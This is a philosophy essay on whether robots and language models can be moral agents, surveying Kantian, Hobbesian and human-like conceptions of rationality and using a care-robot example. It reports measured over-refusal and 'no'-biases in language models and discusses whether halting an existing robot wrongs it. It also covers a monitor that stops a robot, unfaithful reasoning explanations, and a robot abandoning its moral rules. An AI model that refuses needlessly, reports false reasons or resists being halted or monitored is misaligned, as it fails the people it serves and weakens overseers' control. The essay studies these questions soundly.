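A state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to whoever has it. Keshet contrasts such a state with a thermometer's display of 22°C, which is about the temperature only because we read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken.

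The title refers to how a model picks its words. It gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the robot has to complete "I will be back at", and the scores are 2 for "eight", 1 for "nine" and 0 for "ten". With T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 0.5, they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. If it prints "nine", it does so because of a random number, and Keshet is surely right that this is not a choice.

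But designers can remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. The robot would then say "eight" every time, but that wouldn't settle whether it had committed itself. If anything in a language model amounts to deliberation, it is the computation that produces the scores. Keshet's case therefore depends on the fourth step.

He supports that step by describing how developers train a model to predict the next token in human-written text, so that it learns how words go together without learning what they are about. During this training, the model doesn't work from its own output. That is a fair description of the first stage, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't create commitments by itself, but an argument from text prediction alone leaves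 out part of the training that shaped how current models behave.

A functionalist would object that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. Most functionalists would agree, since they also care about what happens between input and output. They could describe a commitment as a state that the robot forms when it makes a promise, and that shapes its later plans, stays in place when something more convenient comes up, and leads it to make amends if it fails. Keshet would say that such a robot still lacks a point of view from which the promise is its own. But he also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he needs to explain why it could be realised in neurons but not in this robot.

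He considers three related objections:

- **The intentional stance.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps us to predict it. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting something doesn't tell us what it is.
- **Compatibilism.** Compatibilists think an action can be free although it has causes, as long as the agent responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, and not reasons, govern what a model does. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. If the probability that the robot goes back rises when Ruth is relying on it and falls when she releases it from the promise, then its statistics follow the reasons fairly well.
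- **Moral arguments.** Models write good ones. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that we ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

His reply about moral arguments seems the most damaging for current models. Many copies of a model run at once, and a copy usually can't see what the others have said, so it is hard to say which of them made a commitment or who would have to keep it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also suggests that the preferences a model reports may have little effect on what it does. But both points depend on how people build and use these systems. A care robot with one body and a lasting record of its promises would at least have earlier commitments to be consistent with.

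### Tonkens's dilemma

In "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009), Ryan Tonkens argues that building a Kantian machine, even if it were possible, would violate Kant's own ethics. Fedotova attributes two reasons to him. First, people would build the machine purely to serve human purposes, and so would treat it merely as a means. Second, they would have to leave it free to act immorally, even though they wanted an artificial moral agent because it would behave well.

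If designers make the machine free, they cannot guarantee that it will do what they built it for, but a machine that is not free is not a Kantian agent. Fedotova thinks this dilemma makes the project more pointless than wrong.

We can use someone as a means without treating them *merely* as a means. A hospital hires nurses because it needs their work, and it does nothing wrong if it also respects them. Kant's discussion of parents in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) is a better guide. Parents bring a person into the world without that person's consent, and Kant concludes that they must try to make the child content with its condition, not that they should have no children. He adds that parents may not destroy a child as if they had manufactured it, because a free being can't be a product of that kind.

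If the builders of a Kantian machine had similar duties, they could not scrap it when a better model came out, and they might have to let it leave the nursing home and do something else. Few companies would want to buy a care robot on those terms. The objection that the machine would be used as a means therefore applies most strongly to how people would probably treat it once it existed. Jeffrey White takes the opposite view from Tonkens in a 2022 reply. He argues that we have a duty to create such machines because they could develop into moral agents with dignity and perhaps rights. Fedotova answers that he says too little about how they would become autonomous.

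### A robot that questions its rules

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, explains in more detail why a praiseworthy machine could not be perfectly safe. In his example, a service robot called MU14 needs to get through a doorway. Frank, a drunk and bad-tempered colleague, is blocking it. MU14 has three beliefs:

- Giving Frank an electric shock would clear the doorway.
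- Giving him a shock would be morally wrong.
- It is right to accept that moral judgment as a guide to action.

MU14 endorses the moral rule if it leaves Frank alone because of the third belief, but not if it does so only to avoid being dismantled, in which case Podschwadek would not call it praiseworthy. However, a robot that can form the third belief can also give it up. Podschwadek thinks an intelligent robot might soon find reasons to do so, because the moral rules we actually live by are incomplete and sometimes conflict. Like people, it might then improve the rules or put up with their gaps, but it might also stop caring about the rules.

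Designers could prevent this by blocking the robot from questioning its moral beliefs, if that is technically possible. Podschwadek says such a robot would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good. In his view, agents need only be able to examine their principles, not do so constantly, since most of us act from habit most of the time.

Kant's holy will is good although it cannot do wrong, but perhaps only an agent that could do wrong deserves praise. One reply uses a kind of case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In Benossi and Bernecker's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has a device that will make Jones choose to do it if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, and Black never uses the device. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible, although he could not have avoided killing Smith.

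Suppose a monitor watches MU14 and will stop it if it is about to shock Frank. MU14 thinks the matter over, decides that shocking him would be wrong, and waits, so the monitor does nothing. If Jones is to blame, MU14 seems to deserve praise, even though Frank was never in danger. Designers might therefore rely on the monitor for safety and leave the robot's reasoning free. This requires a monitor that never fails, which may be harder to build than the robot. And if MU14 knows about the monitor, it is like Kant's shopkeeper, whose honesty may be due to good business sense.

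### Preventing machines from becoming agents

Designers could avoid these problems by preventing robots from ever becoming moral agents. We generally may not prevent children from becoming moral agents. Kant thinks we must not obstruct other people's moral development, and someone who deliberately kept a child from learning right from wrong would seriously harm the child.

Benossi and Bernecker argue that we may keep robots from becoming persons. They consider Allen Wood's view that we should respect rational nature even where it is only potential or partial. This view covers children, people with cognitive impairments, and animals, which have preferences and act on them. They say robots lack even potential or partial rational nature, because anything in a robot that looks like a desire results from our programming. They also argue that we can conceive of and will a world in which everyone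 keeps robots from becoming persons, so the maxim passes Kant's test. They still think Kantian duties restrict how we use robots. For example, we may not build robots that kill people in war, because this would disregard the dignity of the people killed.

The fact that a machine is programmed is a weak reason to doubt that its preferences are real. Evolution gave animals their impulses, and few people think this makes an animal's preferences less real. Wang and colleagues also found that language models have preferences their developers had no obvious reason to train into them.

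A more serious problem is that the permission may never apply. If robots can't become moral agents, there is nothing to prevent. If some robot could, it would have the potential that Benossi and Bernecker deny it has, and Wood's argument would apply to it. It probably matters whether the robot already exists. A company that decides not to build such a robot wrongs nobody, because the robot doesn't exist yet. But a company that halts the development of an existing robot, which already has preferences and has begun to ask whether its rules are right, may owe it something.

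### Alignment without agency

Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that machines cannot be Kantian agents but thinks we can still align them with Kant's ethics. Alignment here means getting AI systems to act according to moral values. The machine would act only on maxims that pass Kant's first formula, the universal-law test. Kant's other formulas refer to humanity, autonomy and a community of lawmakers, which are hard to apply to something without a will. Sanwoolu follows commentators who regard all the formulas as equivalent, so applying the first alone should give the right verdicts.

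We judge some things by a standard without holding them responsible for meeting it. If banking software overpays a customer, it makes an error with moral consequences, but we don't blame the software. A sniffer dog that misses a package of drugs isn't at fault either. By contrast, according to Sanwoolu, a grocer who charges fair prices out of long habit still acts morally, because a grocer is capable of moral deliberation.

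Talbot and colleagues object that only moral agents are subject to rules of Kant's kind, and that we should judge machines by the consequences of what they do. But a company can require that its software never deceive customers even if the duties belong to the company and not to the software.

A robot aligned as Sanwoolu proposes would have only one of the three things that "morality in machines" can mean. It would conform to morality, but it wouldn't act for moral reasons or be answerable. If it didn't come back at eight, Ruth could complain only to the people who made or ran it.

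Some maxims fail Kant's test because we can't *will* them as universal laws, and a machine without a will can't have a contradiction in its will. It could drop this part of the test, but then it would lose Kant's argument for helping others. It could instead ask what a human being could will in its place. That seems better, though the argument would then depend on our needs and not the machine's.

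Setting aside the humanity formula may also lose something, unless the formulas really are equivalent. The humanity formula gave even a machine with no needs a reason to help Ruth, and it rules out a murder however someone describes it. The verdicts of the universal-law test, by contrast, depend on how someone describes the maxim. A person who sees that a verdict is absurd can reconsider the description, but an aligned machine that cannot question its principles would have to rely on someone else to notice.

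## Reasoning as humans do (human-like rationality)

Human-like rationality is the kind of practical reasoning a good nurse uses when she can tell that a rule has led to an absurd result, often before she can say what is wrong with the rule. She has looked after hundreds of patients, it bothers her when one of them is upset, and her colleagues would object if she followed the rule anyway.

The phrase "human-like" combines four claims about what a moral agent needs:

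- **Limits.** The agent has to decide with too little time, information and computing power to work everything out.
- **Practical wisdom.** It needs trained judgment that no set of rules could replace.
- **Emotion.** It needs feelings that tell it what matters and move it to act.
- **Membership.** It has to belong to a community whose members blame each other and ask each other for justifications.

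Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others. Typical adults fit all four descriptions, but morality may not require them all.

### Reasoning within limits

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't maximize expected utility, because they rarely know all their options and couldn't compare them all if they did. Instead they search until they find an option that is good enough. Simon called this kind of reasoning bounded rationality.

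Machines have limits too. Suppose the care robot could do any of 30 small favours for patients tonight, and the favours affect each other (a chat in one room may wake someone in the next). To be sure of finding the best combination, it would have to compare about a billion (2³⁰). A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about one second. With 50 favours it would need 13 days, and with 60 it would need almost 37 years. Each extra favour doubles the time, so a computer twice as fast could consider only one more favour in the same time.

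*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity analysis to the main moral theories. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of the problems an agent faces in following consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics are intractable by this standard, especially if the agent has to meet the theory's ideal perfectly. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

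Moral rules such as "keep your promises" take very little computation to apply, but someone first has to find out that they are good. Stenseke points out that this takes complex reasoning, a lot of learning or a great deal of moral knowledge, unless we simply trust the rules we inherited.

It seems strange to require an agent to be limited in order to be moral. If the robot could see the best combination of favours at once, that wouldn't make it less moral. Limits do affect what we can blame agents for. For example, nobody can reasonably blame a nurse for missing the best of a billion schedules. Any agent we could build will also need shortcuts because of its limits. But a machine's limits differ from ours, so its shortcuts needn't be the ones people use.

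### Ideal agents and actual practices

Brożek and Janik (2019), in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents*, think philosophers have been comparing machines with the wrong thing. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Kantianism and utilitarianism describe idealised agents, and no human being could ever be one.
2. A machine could approximate such an agent more easily than a human could.
3. Actual moral practices are different. They are complex, vary between cultures and rely on intuition.
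4. To be a moral agent, one has to be able to take part in these practices, which means meeting an internal condition and an external one.
5. Existing AI systems meet neither, so they are not moral agents.

Machines fail the internal condition because emotions don't drive their behaviour. The external condition concerns whether others recognise the machine as a moral agent. Brożek and Janik think the two failures are connected, because the more human-like machines become, the more likely people will be to recognise them as moral agents.

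The first step fits what we know about how people decide. Wilks observes in *A moral companion* that both Kantian and utilitarian traditions appeal to calculations that nobody carries out, while people mostly rely on rules of thumb and comparisons with earlier cases. A utilitarian can reply that the theory specifies which acts are right but not how we should decide, so a nurse who never does such calculations could still be a good utilitarian.

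The second step is true only when machines are compared with people. A machine can add up more consequences than a person can, and it doesn't get tired. But if Stenseke is right, the machine would still be nowhere near the ideal utilitarian, who finds the best option every time.

Brożek and Janik limited their conclusion to machines "at the current stage of their development", and that stage has passed. They had in mind a Kantian or utilitarian machine that acts on abstract rules and does not fit a community's intuitions. This describes a language model poorly, because it has learned from an enormous record of those intuitions. Their point about emotion is harder to dismiss, and so is the fourth step, which makes taking part in human practices a condition of moral agency.

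### Judgment without a rulebook

Aristotle thought that a young person could be good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is about particular situations, which people get to know only through experience. The philosopher John McDowell developed this view in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that however carefully you wrote down your moral outlook as rules, cases would eventually turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would strike you as wrong.

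Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used McDowell's claim in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their argument like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, which means reducing it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
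3. So machines can't exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser intend this to apply to every future machine. The post replies that machine learning might get around the first premise, because programmers then supply examples instead of principles. This reply is much stronger now than in 2015, because nobody wrote down the principles by which a language model distinguishes a tactful remark from a cruel one. The model's billions of numerical weights are not the kind of code McDowell was discussing, even if one insists that they are a set of instructions and so codify its judgment, if it has any. If they count as a code, a complete description of a nurse's brain probably does too.

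Learning from examples has its own costs, which a standard result in learning theory makes precise. Suppose we want the robot to learn when it may wake a patient, and describe each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is in pain. Let |H| be the number of rules the robot treats as possible, ε the share of new cases it may get wrong, and δ the chance we accept that the learning fails. If one of the possible rules is correct, the number of labelled examples that will be enough is

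n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Let ε be 0.05 and δ be 0.01. If the correct rule is a simple list in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, there are 3²⁰ possible rules and about 530 examples are enough. If any pattern of features might be correct, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different situations.

If McDowell is right that morality can't be reduced to a simple list of rules, a learner needs either a huge amount of experience or good initial assumptions about which patterns are likely. People presumably start with some such assumptions. The examples it learns from also need correct labels, so someone must already know when it is right to wake a patient. A learner that relies on trial and error will wrongly wake some patients while it learns.

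Any agent needs something like practical wisdom to act well in unfamiliar situations that no rulebook covers. This is a fact about morality, so it applies to machines as much as to us. But moral agency can't require much practical wisdom. Aristotle thought young people could be good at geometry but lacked practical wisdom, and we still blame eighteen-year-olds for breaking promises.

### Feeling and the right reasons

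In their second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine might behave better than people. In the blog post's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so only 5% of the time. Most of us would be tempted to send the machine.

Purves and his colleagues object that the machine would not be killing for the right reasons, though they feel the temptation too. They compare it to a soldier who has no moral feelings but never breaks the laws of war. We would still be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited people like him. They think this uneasiness reflects a genuine reason against such weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a difference of 15 percentage points justifies using the machine.

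The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that a machine can't act for the right reasons because it has no feelings. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises her argument, we can't value anything without feeling, and we can't act for moral reasons without valuing something. We don't need to have felt every kind of pain, because a basic acquaintance with pain lets us imagine the rest, but algorithms lack even that basic acquaintance.

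Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a moral agent needs four capacities: to act intentionally, to possess moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand morality. Semler argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness. Someone can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular, and this counts as a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is wrong.

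Semler also doubts that our own feelings help us understand others as much as we think. We know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Someone who has been sad shouldn't assume that they therefore understand depression.

These examples are convincing, but they all involve people who have felt something. Véliz claims only that a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, and Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness. Semler therefore asks what this minimal experience would add. A being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing might injure someone, explain why that was wrong and offer compensation. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is responsible.

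Whether this is persuasive depends on what we think blame is for. If its purpose is to get wrongdoers to recognise their reasons and change what they do, the being can do everything we ask. But many victims also want the wrongdoer to feel bad about what happened, which this being would not do, even if its apology were accurate.

### What psychopathy shows

Since we can't examine a being without feelings, we can look instead at people whose feelings are unusual. Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. If people need emotion to grasp morality, those with psychopathy should have trouble telling moral rules from mere conventions.

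The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic patients in secure hospitals. He described children breaking moral rules, for example by hitting someone, and conventional ones, for example by talking in class, and asked whether each act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong but talking wouldn't. The psychopathic patients didn't clearly distinguish between the two, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they said that both kinds of act would still be wrong. He suggested that they wanted to appear reformed.

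Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) used a forced-choice version of the task with 109 prisoners, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they separated moral from conventional wrongs. A meta-analysis of 23 studies by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found only weak relations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment, with correlations of 0.16 for decisions about dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning.

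Many people with psychopathy therefore probably know what is wrong, at least well enough to answer questions about it. Semler mentions two explanations of their behaviour that don't make empathy a condition of moral agency. They may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but don't care about it. Or they may not be full moral agents, because they have wider problems in governing themselves by reasons. A person who can't stick to a plan for their own benefit, for example, may also be unable to keep a promise. We can't tell from the studies of judgment which explanation is right, because those studies measure what people say about stories.

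Brain injuries suggest that emotion may matter most while people are learning. Saver and Damasio (1991) studied a man who made disastrous decisions after surgery damaged his frontal lobes in adulthood, but still did well on tests of moral reasoning. Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and reasoned about morality like young children. Two patients are not much evidence, but if the pattern holds, emotion is part of how humans come to understand morality, and a machine might come to understand it in some other way.

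### Kennett's argument from autism

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency doesn't rest on empathy. She thought that autistic people and people with psychopathy both have impaired empathy. But many autistic people are conscientious and try hard to work out what they owe to others, whereas people with psychopathy are often indifferent. Kennett therefore proposed that people with psychopathy are indifferent because they lack a concern to act on reasons, a view close to Kant's.

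Critics reply that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. On an account that Semler reports, autistic people find cognitive empathy harder but have plenty of affective empathy, and the reverse is true of people with psychopathy. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which would make Kennett's evidence count against Kennett's own view.

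Both sides may be relying on too simple a picture of autism. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) found that reduced brain responses to another person's pain were associated with alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has also argued that misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people.

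Aaltola's conclusion doesn't follow either. As Semler points out, people with psychopathy differ from other people in many ways besides lacking affective empathy, so comparing the two groups can't show that this lack causes their behavior.

Even if Kennett is right that some people are moral without empathy, their concern for others might still be emotional. Victoria McGeer (2008) suggested that for some autistic people this concern grows out of a strong feeling for order and fairness. Kennett's argument is therefore better evidence that moral agents don't all need the same feelings than that they need none.

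### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up in a slave-owning town and believes that he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. As he leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Soon afterwards Huck meets two men hunting for runaways, but he can't bring himself to report Jim. He tells them that the man on his raft is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Then he feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong.

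Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), describes Huck's dilemma over turning Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. According to Bennett, Huck has arguments for doing so, but only feelings against it. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. On her view, Huck therefore helps Jim for the reason that makes it right to help him, and he deserves praise for it.

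Arpaly's reading of Huck Finn counts against any theory on which moral agents must approve of their own reasons. Podschwadek's robot MU14 had to believe that it was right to follow its moral judgment before it could be praiseworthy. Huck believes that he ought to follow his conscience but doesn't follow it, and he still seems praiseworthy.

A Kantian can reply that Huck may be torn between two moral demands, not simply between morality and feeling, because Jim's remark reminds him of a promise. The Kantian can add that Huck is able to reflect on what he is doing, even if he does it badly, so his story doesn't show that a being unable to reflect could be moral. The story still shows that a person's stated principles can be a poor guide to the reasons they act on. An examiner who asked Huck to justify himself would have marked him down for helping Jim.

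### Belonging to a practice

P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that we normally treat each other as participants in relationships. We expect goodwill, and we feel grateful when we get it and resentful when we don't. Ho builds on this in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* to argue that some moral reasons are available to humans but not to robots.

In one of Ho's examples, Jane falls on the stairs and a stranger, Charlie, walks past without helping. She is entitled to resent this. In another version, Jane says she can get up by herself, but Charlie helps her anyway. Ho thinks this can be justified, because Charlie is showing the goodwill that people expect of each other. A robot with no feelings or personhood can't show goodwill, so it might be wrong for the robot to give the same unwanted help.

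This seems plausible for the care robot, which should probably be slower than a nurse to insist when Ruth refuses help. But the example depends on Charlie's goodwill, not his species. Ho accepts that the argument wouldn't apply to a robot that was a person.

Answerability seems to require some ability to take part in a practice, since it makes little sense to demand justification from someone who can't understand the demand. But it can't require that other people accept the agent as a participant. Jim is a moral agent even though Huck's neighbours wrongly regard him as property and think they owe him no justification. So if Brożek and Janik's external condition means actual recognition, it wrongly excludes Jim. If it means only that others would have good reason to recognise the agent, it depends on what the agent is like and adds nothing to the internal condition.

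Membership in the moral community may take more than being a moral agent. In the doctoral thesis, Semler argues that a machine without consciousness could be fully responsible for its actions and still be unsuited to certain roles in that community. Consoling a bereaved patient might be one of them, since the patient is comforted partly by knowing that the other person feels something too.

### Whether only organisms can reason

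The English philosopher Mary Midgley rejected the idea that reason is independent of our animal nature. In *Could an AI follow the moral law*, Whyman uses Midgley's book *Beast and Man* to argue against Kant. If morality depends only on rationality, as Kant thinks, an AI with no sensory experience could be a moral agent, and perhaps a better one than we are because it would have no animal desires to confuse it. Midgley argued instead that many animals reason in some way, and that human reason evolved to serve human purposes. Whyman concludes that we can't conceive of an intelligence that isn't also an organism.

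The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Evolution explains how we came to reason, but it doesn't follow that nothing could come to reason by another route. If reasoning takes many forms across the animal kingdom, that is some evidence against tying it to one kind of body. A Midgleyan could answer that reasoning requires purposes of one's own, and that only living things have purposes because only living things have needs. This is a serious argument, but someone who thinks a machine could acquire purposes through training will not accept that only living things have them.

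Whyman also gives three reasons to prefer Midgley's view: it fits our experience of moral deliberation, it fits our experience of animals and existing AIs, and it protects the moral value of human life in an age of AI. Our experience of existing AIs changes every few months, so it can't support a claim about all possible AIs. The last reason explains why we might want the view to be true, but doesn't show that it is.

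Critics of the human-like conception often call it parochial because it treats facts about humans as requirements for every moral agent. Semler makes a similar complaint about the argument from feeling. The complaint is fair against Whyman's conclusion and against the claim that every moral agent needs human emotions.

But this objection is less damaging if the question is about moral conformity among humans. What counts as a promise, an insult or a tactful silence depends on human customs, and a machine that didn't know them would wrong people without realising it. The care robot needs to know that "I'm fine" can mean the opposite, though it may not need to feel anything when it hears those words.

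### From combined designs to a constitution

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) was for years the standard discussion of how to build a moral machine. It contrasts top-down designs, in which engineers program a moral theory, with bottom-up designs, in which a system learns from experience. The principles in a top-down system are clear but hard to apply. Bottom-up systems adapt better, but it is hard to know what they have learned. Wallach and Allen thought a moral machine would have to combine the two, and would probably also need something like emotions and social skills.

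In 2009 this was mostly a plan. Developers of language models now routinely do something similar by training a model on human writing and then training it further towards principles that people have written.

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, favours starting from the bottom, with close attention to the human practices in which a machine will work. For the care robot, this would mean studying how nurses on the ward handle promises before consulting a theory of promising. But practices can be bad. If the nurses routinely tell confused patients "your son is on his way" to keep them quiet, a robot that learned from them would do the same, so it needs some standard that doesn't come from the ward.

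In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude language models, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. The company accepts that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to argue a model out of. But rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw, so Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment and to explain the rules it does set.

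It also raises a concern about what a model learns from following a bad rule. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might generalise from this and come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. This concern resembles Aristotle's view that we become just or unjust by acting justly or unjustly.

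The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, it also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, even where Claude's own ethical judgment favors doing so. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. A practically wise person would not normally accept such a restriction, but she might if she had reason to suspect that her judgment was distorted. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but researchers have to test the models to find out what they do.

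### Testing moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, set out how to do this in "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. This is close to the difference between moral conformity and acting for moral reasons. They describe three difficulties:

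- **Facsimile.** A model may imitate moral reasoning that it found in its training data.
- **Multidimensionality.** The right answer often depends on many considerations at once, and a small change in the situation can alter which of them matter.
- **Pluralism.** People in different cultures reasonably disagree, and the same model serves all of them.

To deal with the first difficulty, they recommend tests that are designed to trick a model and that it is unlikely to have seen in training. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest but isn't incest. A model that objects to it as incest has probably matched a pattern, whereas a competent one might point out that the child's family relationships would be confusing.

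We need such tests partly because fluent language is persuasive. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for our tendency to see a mind behind human-sounding text, much as we see faces in clouds. They add that some of these impressions could still be correct, and that we need separate evidence for each capacity.

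People find models' moral advice impressive. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column, and had GPT-4o answer them too. A sample of 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. But the study measured how good the advice seemed, and a tactful style alone could have produced the slight advantage.

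Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the decisions that several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans made in 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning that they favoured doing nothing more often than the people did.

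In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias the people didn't have. Such a model might advise you against reporting a colleague and also against keeping quiet about her. The bias appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and a comparison of models at different stages of training suggested that it came from the later training that turns them into chatbots. Newer models may not share it, but the finding still matters for the combined approach, because the training that was supposed to improve the models' judgment seems to have made it less consistent.

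In "The Pluralistic Moral Gap" (2025), Giuseppe Russo and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched people well when people largely agreed, but much less well when they didn't. If a dilemma divides people evenly, a model that always gives the same answer will differ from the population, but so will any one person with a settled opinion. The mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models fail where practical wisdom is most necessary. The models also appealed to a narrower range of values than people did, which is more worrying because a model that never considers loyalty, for example, can't weigh it correctly.

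None of these comparisons shows why a model answers as it does. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025) came closer by analysing the reasoning that models wrote in more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least one of these kinds of text is probably a poor guide to what produced the answer. People often invent reasons after the fact too, and Huck's account of himself was entirely wrong. We can compare his account with what he did when the two men asked about the raft. Researchers can test a model's explanation with Hooker and Kim's check, by changing the number of lives at stake or the duties involved.

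## The same cases under each conception, and the view that none is required

Changing the details of a dilemma can show which considerations affect a model's answer. Whether responding to those considerations makes the model moral depends on what morality requires, and the same machine can count as moral under one of the four conceptions of practical rationality but not under another.

The table shows which kinds of rationality each of nine cases has. The perfect planner's only goal is to calculate more digits of pi, and the reliable bargainer is a machine that keeps its agreements because a good record benefits it. An asterisk in a cell means that having that kind of rationality, or part of it, could make the case moral in one of our three senses (conformity, acting for moral reasons and answerability) but not in another.

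| Case | Instrumental | Hobbesian | Kantian | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | In chess only | No | No | No |
| Perfect planner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reliable bargainer | Yes | Yes* | No | No |
| Child of four | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Partly* |
| Adult with severe psychopathy | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed* |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes* | Disputed | Partly |
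| Program that applies Kant's test | No | No | Test only* | No |
| Present language-model agent | Probably | Doubtful | Disputed | Partly* |

### The disputed cells

Even showing that a thermostat is not an agent takes some argument. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A thermostat has a reading, a target and a switch, so one could claim that it qualifies. But List also accepts Dennett's intentional stance as a test for agency, and treating a thermostat as an agent predicts no more than describing its switch does. A thermostat also has no other way to reach its target if the boiler breaks.

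The chess program isn't rational in the Hobbesian sense, because it protects its king but not itself. The planner isn't either, because it would let a faster machine replace it.

The bargainer conforms as long as its agreements benefit it, and we can influence it with penalties, which is some reason to call it answerable. But it doesn't act for moral reasons. The same is true of a corporation that cares only about profit. List says such a firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested maximizer better than any human does. The corporation's Kantian cell is disputed because Hess argues that a company can give moral principles priority without feeling anything.

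The four-year-old who shares a toy may act for a moral reason without being fully answerable. The child can also make a simple bargain but is bad at thinking about next week, so the Hobbesian cell is marked "partly". Some adults with psychopathy also have difficulty with their own long-term interests. The other two cells for adults with psychopathy depend on whether they lack the capacity for moral concern or only fail to use it.

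A machine that did only what the Kantian program permitted might conform to morality quite well. But the program itself fails the instrumental test, because it only evaluates maxims and something else has to act.

The language-model agent probably passes that test, since it will usually fetch a key if it needs one to open a door. There is little evidence that such models care about their own benefit. They have learned a lot about human customs, which helps them conform, but if moral reasons require feeling, this knowledge isn't enough.

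### How the four conceptions fit together

The Hobbesian, Kantian and human-like conceptions all include some means-end reasoning. An agent that wants to survive has to find ways to do so. Kant's argument for helping others relies on the principle that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means. A kind nurse who could never work out how to get a patient a glass of water would be a poor practical reasoner.

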